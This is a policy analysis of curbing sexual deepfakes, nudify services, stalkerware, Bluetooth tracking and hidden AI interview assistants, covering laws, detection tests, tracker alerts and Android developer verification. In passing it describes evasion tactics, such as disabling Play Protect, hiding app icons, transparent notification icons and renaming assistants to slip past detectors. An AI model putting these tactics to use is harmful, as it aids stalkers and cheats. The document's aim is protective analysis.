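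Most other American laws on sexual fakes concern the image. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish a fake, but not those who publish models, teach others to make fakes or request pictures. Medeiros and colleagues found 4chan users discussing which activities the law missed and moving to private messaging groups that they believed it didn't cover. Several states punish the creation of fakes, but Ding and colleagues note that those laws don't clearly define who counts as a creator. A court could conceivably include the person who trained the model, but criminal courts usually resolve such doubts in the defendant's favour.

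Publishers can also be guilty of aiding a crime if they intend to help someone commit it. In 2018 an American court sentenced Taylor Huddleston to 33 months in prison over NanoCore, a program for remotely controlling other people's computers. The software had legitimate uses, but he had sold it on a hacking forum and admitted that he intended some buyers to use it illegally. Prosecutors would have much less evidence of intent against a developer who posts similar code for free and never deals with its users.

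### The case for leaving publishers alone

The best argument for leaving publishers alone is that most of what they publish is harmless and they can't control how others use it. Hawkins and colleagues examined nearly 11,000 Stable Diffusion models and found that 7.3% depicted real people and 3.7% had openly sexual titles. A law that made publishers liable for every later use would also put people who upload harmless models at risk, many of them hobbyists with no lawyer and no income from their work.

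Hosts that fear liability also remove too much. In October 2020 the American recording industry told GitHub that youtube-dl, a free program for downloading videos, broke the anti-circumvention rule. GitHub took it down, and users quickly posted copies elsewhere. Three weeks later, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the program didn't break any digital lock, GitHub restored it and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers in such disputes. In the meantime, journalists and archivists who used the program lost access to its main repository, while people who wanted to pirate music could still find copies.

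Removing adapted models also leaves the general ones in place. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the adapted models against the 18 general models they were adapted from. On a five-point scale of how harmful the pictures were, the adapted models scored 3.42 on requests in their speciality, and the general ones averaged 3.07. But the test covered harms from violence to political misinformation, and didn't measure how well a model reproduces a specific woman, which is what a LoRA of her adds.

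Those objections are persuasive for general models and code. They are much weaker for a LoRA that someone built from a private person's photographs and labelled as suitable for nudity, because its likely use is obvious and removing it would hardly affect honest users. A narrow rule could cover publishers who design or promote a model for making sexual images of real people without consent, and hosts that keep such models after a specific warning. It would spare developers of general tools but miss uploaders who leave out tags that reveal a model's purpose, so sites would still need a rule like Civitai's that covers models of real people however they are described.

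### Does enforcement still help?

On a pessimistic view, copies make enforcement futile. DeepNude's makers withdrew it after a day of heavy press coverage, but people were still using its code to make fake nude images of women a year later. Archives keep models that the original hosts delete. Experienced users on 4chan share their tools and teach newcomers, and each of them can make images for many other people.

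The alternative view is that most customers won't make the effort to run a model at home. Celebrity models on Civitai averaged fewer than 600,000 downloads a month up to the end of 2024, while the nudify sites counted in 2026 averaged about 40 million monthly visitors. The figures come from different years and measure different things, because one download can produce any number of pictures and a visitor may produce none. But the gap is so wide that paid and free-trial websites almost certainly reach far more people than models run at home.

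Forum posts also suggest that running a model at home is not easy, since thousands of people ask strangers for pictures and mostly get no answer. When Reddit users lost access to an app, they traded links to other apps, whose sellers enforcers can also pursue. The Reddit material shows little sign of customers moving to models on their own computers.

For nudify tools, the evidence therefore favours enforcement, but open-source copies are getting easier to use. Cui and colleagues note that many methods now need only one photograph, whereas making a LoRA takes about 20. Customers also don't need a powerful computer if a company runs the adapted model for them. Enforcement will keep working only if it also reaches the people who turn copies back into convenient services.

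Hidden assistants are harder to regulate because many of their users can install a free version in minutes and need only an ordinary AI account to run it. Closing Cluely would stop its advertising and inconvenience its less technical customers, but a software engineer could still cheat. Employers will therefore have to rely more on detecting these assistants during interviews.

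## Blocking the product on the device or in the call

Blocking on the device or in the call can work even against a free copy with no seller, which can escape most enforcement. A scanner can recognise a hidden monitoring app on a phone whether a company sold it or a jealous partner built it from public code. An interviewer who meets a candidate in person doesn't need to know which assistant the candidate would have used. The drawback is that the person being deceived, or someone acting for her, has to have the protection, notice the warning and be free to act on it.

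### Finding stalkerware on a phone

Most Android phones come with Google Play Protect, which scans installed apps, including those from outside Google's store. Owners can also add another security app. In September 2025 the testing lab AV-Comparatives and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) tried Play Protect and 12 other products against 17 stalkerware apps (AV-Comparatives, *Stalkerware Test 2025*, 2025). The testers bought the most expensive licence for each app, installed it on a Samsung phone as the seller instructed, and granted every permission. Where the seller suggested it, they also hid the icon and deleted traces of the installation. Then they ran each security product's scans, including the strictest.

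Malwarebytes found all 17 apps. Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky and McAfee each found 16, and Avast, Avira and F-Secure each found 15. Norton and Sophos each found 14, G Data found 11 and Trend Micro found 10. Play Protect, the only one of the 13 that most people already have, found the fewest, nine.

Several sellers tell customers to switch Play Protect off during installation, and the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV Comparatives stalkerware detection is still a mixed bag* (2025) gives this as the reason Play Protect scored 53%. If that is right, the score understates how many of these apps Play Protect can recognise, but it is still a fair estimate of the protection a woman gets when her partner has followed the seller's instructions. The other products had an advantage because the testers installed them after the stalkerware, so their scores apply to an owner who already suspects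 something and checks the phone.

A scanner's good score may not last. EFF reports that in a similar test in 2021, G Data was the only product that found everything, and the next best found 80–85%. Four years later G Data missed six of 17 apps. Scanners that look for known apps need constant updating, since sellers can easily change an app's name and files. Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings compared 82 versions of four stalkerware brands in *Catch Me If You Scan*. They recommend judging apps by what they do, such as hiding their icons or reading the contents of other apps' screens. This should also work better on open-source copies.

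Detecting more stalkerware risks more false alarms. Many stalkerware apps read the screen through Android's accessibility services, which exist for disabled users, and a parental app may track location as constantly as stalkerware does. AV-Comparatives published detection rates but no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether the products with the highest scores also flag more legitimate apps.

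Google has also tightened the privacy controls in Android itself, but this had little effect on stalkerware up to 2022. In *Thwart Me If You Can*, Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) analysed 8,428 samples collected by the end of 2022. Android 11 had narrowed apps' access to phone numbers, yet 136 of the 335 samples written for that version or later still logged calls. Android's privacy controls mostly work by asking the person holding the phone for permission, and during installation that person is the stalker. The samples predate Android 14, which limits accessibility services more strictly. Jadhav and colleagues expected those limits to have more effect.

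Some developers followed a rule in a way that undermined its purpose. Android requires a visible notification while certain apps run in the background, so the developers of the monitoring app mLite gave the notification a transparent icon. Other developers, such as those of TheTruthSpy, kept writing for old versions of Android, which Vijay and colleagues think let them avoid newer restrictions.

### When the warning is dangerous

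Most of the products in the 2025 test showed a vague message such as "Threat detected" and recommended removing the app immediately. Only Kaspersky's product warned that removal could have consequences. None removed the app automatically, which was the right choice because doing so could alert the abuser.

All the products also showed the alert on the phone itself, where stalkerware that takes screenshots or copies notifications can pass it to the abuser. The Coalition Against Stalkerware recommends a separate channel such as email, but AV-Comparatives found that no product used one. Email isn't safe if the abuser knows the password. AV-Comparatives advises victims to start from another device, such as a trusted computer, and to keep evidence if they plan to report the spying.

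Some victims can't act on a warning. Jadhav and colleagues note that an abuser may take the phone and reinstall the app, force the victim to reinstall it, or give her a new phone with the app already on it. A detection rate therefore doesn't measure how many people a scanner helps, and there seem to be no figures on what victims do after an alert or what happens to them.

### Tracker alerts

Bluetooth trackers show how a company can warn someone who isn't its customer. Trackers such as Apple's AirTag are small tags for finding lost keys or luggage. Nearby phones pick up a tag's signal and pass its location to the owner, so a stalker can hide one in a woman's bag and follow her. Since May 2024, both iPhones and Android phones have warned their users when someone else's compatible tracker seems to be moving with them. The woman would get this warning even if she had no account with the tag's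 maker and didn't suspect she was being tracked. She could then make the tag play a sound and see instructions for disabling it.

The alerts became this broad only when Apple and Google cooperated. Two years earlier, Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick (2022), in *AirGuard*, found that Apple's protection left billions of Android users "in the dark" and that the Android app Apple had released was inadequate. They wrote their own app, which gained tens of thousands of active users, a success for a university project but a tiny number compared with the number of Android phones.

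A warning does little good if the victim has to ask for it, as with Tile, another tracker brand. According to *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025), a person without Tile's app mostly couldn't detect a Tile. Someone who installed the app had to find the scan in a sub-menu and stay on that screen for about ten minutes, which few people would do unless they already suspected a tracker.

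Vijay and colleagues propose alerts for stalkerware, similar to tracker alerts. Android would regularly show an alert that can't be dismissed if an app does something risky after installation, such as hiding its icon while reading the phone's location. The idea is good because the owner doesn't have to install anything, and the person who set up the app couldn't dismiss the alert in advance. But it is riskier than a tracker alert because a man using stalkerware can often see the screen of the phone showing the alert, unlike a man following a tag.

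### Android's identity check for developers

Google is also starting to require Android developers to register each app and prove their identity, even if they distribute the app from their own websites. Otherwise, the app can't be installed in the normal way on a certified device, which means nearly every phone that comes with Google's apps.

Registration opened to all developers in March 2026, and the rule took effect on 30 September for participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that the rule will start to apply worldwide in January 2027, first in seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Google will extend it to every source of apps over the following months. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs.

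There are several exceptions:

- An experienced user can turn on an "advanced flow" for unregistered apps. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists the steps, which include unlocking a developer setting, confirming that nobody is applying pressure, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours.
- Apps installed from a connected computer with Google's developer tool skip the wait, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*.
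- Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing a government ID.
- Phones that run Android without Google's services aren't covered.

The last stage of the rollout matters most for stalkerware, because its sellers distribute it mainly through their own websites. They will have to choose between giving Google a verified identity, which investigators might be able to obtain, and sending customers through the advanced flow. That flow was designed to counter scammers, not stalkers. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) explains that the restart cuts off a scammer who is on the line and that the one-day wait removes the sense of urgency scammers create. However, a husband who knows his wife's PIN can start the process one evening and finish it the next. The delay should work better against someone who gets only a few minutes alone with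 the phone.

Registration also doesn't involve checking what the app does. A stalkerware seller could register under a false name, much as TheTruthSpy's developers used forged identities to collect payments. Google could then cancel the registration, giving it more control over apps from outside its store than it has had before. Google has presented the scheme mainly as a defence against scams, so it is unclear whether Google will use that control against stalkerware.

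The same control worries open-source developers. The campaign Keep Android Open objects to the fee, the ID requirement and Google's power to decide what people may install on their own phones. It argues that malware authors can register while dissidents often can't safely, and that Google can tighten the advanced flow whenever it likes because the flow is part of Google's own services. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) adds that making developers register their legal names endangers some of them.

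Google's registration requirement is particularly hard for F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, to meet. *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* (It's FOSS) explains that F-Droid won't force its volunteers to register with Google and can't register their apps itself without claiming ownership of other people's work. The 50-device allowance doesn't help, since a useful free app soon has more users than that.

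The campaign overstates its case when it says that Google will block every unregistered app with no way to opt out, but its other objections are stronger. *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a balanced view from LineageOS, a project that makes a version of Android without Google's services. LineageOS says that fraud is a real problem and that restricting developers is a convenient side effect of solving it this way. The scheme would be hard to justify as a measure against stalkerware alone, because it burdens everyone who installs unregistered software on their own phone and only delays partners who live with the victim, the people most likely to spy on her.

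### Detecting hidden assistants

Soon after Cluely launched, other companies offered software that they said could detect it. Validia, a San Francisco start-up, released Truely, a free program that raises an alert if Cluely is running. SFist's *Tech bro builds app to cheat on everything* (2025) notes that Truely, like Cluely, came from a Columbia student. Proctaroo, an exam-monitoring company, said its software could flag hidden programs like Cluely during a test. *Startups Launch Detection Tools Against AI Cheating App Cluely* reports that Cluely's chief executive, Roy Lee, dismissed both and compared them to the games industry's failed attempts to stop cheating.

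Truely works only if the candidate cooperates, because the interviewer has to ask the candidate to install it before the call (Product Hunt's *Truely by Validia*). It can inspect only the computer it is installed on, so it wouldn't detect an assistant on a second device. A detector that looks specifically for Cluely may also miss a free copy that its user has renamed or altered.

Other products look for behaviour that suggests cheating, such as long pauses, eye movements that suggest reading, or oddly polished answers. Proctor360's *How Cluely Threatens Remote Interviews and Hiring Tests* argues that this is necessary because a recording of the call won't reliably show the assistant. Proctor360 sells exam monitoring, so it has an interest in saying this. Behavioural signs don't depend on which assistant the candidate uses, but an honest candidate may also pause, look away or speak from notes.

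No independent test of these detectors against hidden assistants seems to exist. The closest thing is a vendor's demonstration in *How Fabric Detects Cluely*, where Vijayvergiya (2026) describes buying a Cluely subscription and using it in an interview on Fabric, his company's platform. A single planned trial can show that detection is possible, but it can't provide an error rate.

The error rate matters because most candidates are honest. Suppose 5% of candidates use an assistant to generate answers, roughly the share Gartner's survey implies, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 candidates, it would flag 45 cheats and about 48 honest people. An employer who rejected everyone flagged would be wrong about more than half of them, and no one has shown that a detector this accurate exists.

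Older exam-monitoring software gives little reason for confidence that such software can catch cheating. In an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, published in 2021, researchers asked six of 30 students to cheat on an exam monitored by the program Proctorio. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. The experiment was small and predated hidden AI assistants, which are harder to see than most older cheating methods.

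Monitoring also burdens honest candidates, who have to let someone else's software inspect their personal computer or watch them through a webcam at home. In 2022 a federal judge in Ohio ruled that Cleveland State, a public university, had violated a student's constitutional rights by making him show his bedroom on camera before a test. Private employers don't face the same constitutional limit.

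Meeting in person avoids most of these problems. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person interview round. ACCA, a global accountancy body, announced that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because of cheating. Cheating in person is harder but still possible, as the South Korean tax candidate with a pinhole camera and a hidden earpiece showed. In-person interviews also cost more, and they exclude some people who live far away, care for relatives or have disabilities that make travel difficult. An employer can limit the cost by interviewing only the finalists in person.

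### Faked images and voices

Labels and detectors can help someone who might be fooled by a fake. Some AI companies add a hidden watermark or a signed record of origin to what their models produce, so a viewer with the right tool can confirm that a picture came from a particular generator. A picture without a label may still be fake, because people running an open-source model can leave the label out and many platforms strip the record when someone uploads the file. Detection software estimates whether a picture or recording is artificial, but it misses some fakes, flags some real material, and does worse on generators it wasn't trained on. For a phone call in a cloned voice, hanging up and calling the person back on a known number is more reliable than detection software.

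These measures do little for a woman depicted in a fake nude, who already knows the picture is fake. A label could help her convince an employer or a school of that, but it wouldn't remove the picture or make it less humiliating. Blocking a program on her own phone wouldn't protect her either, because the nudify tool doesn't run there.
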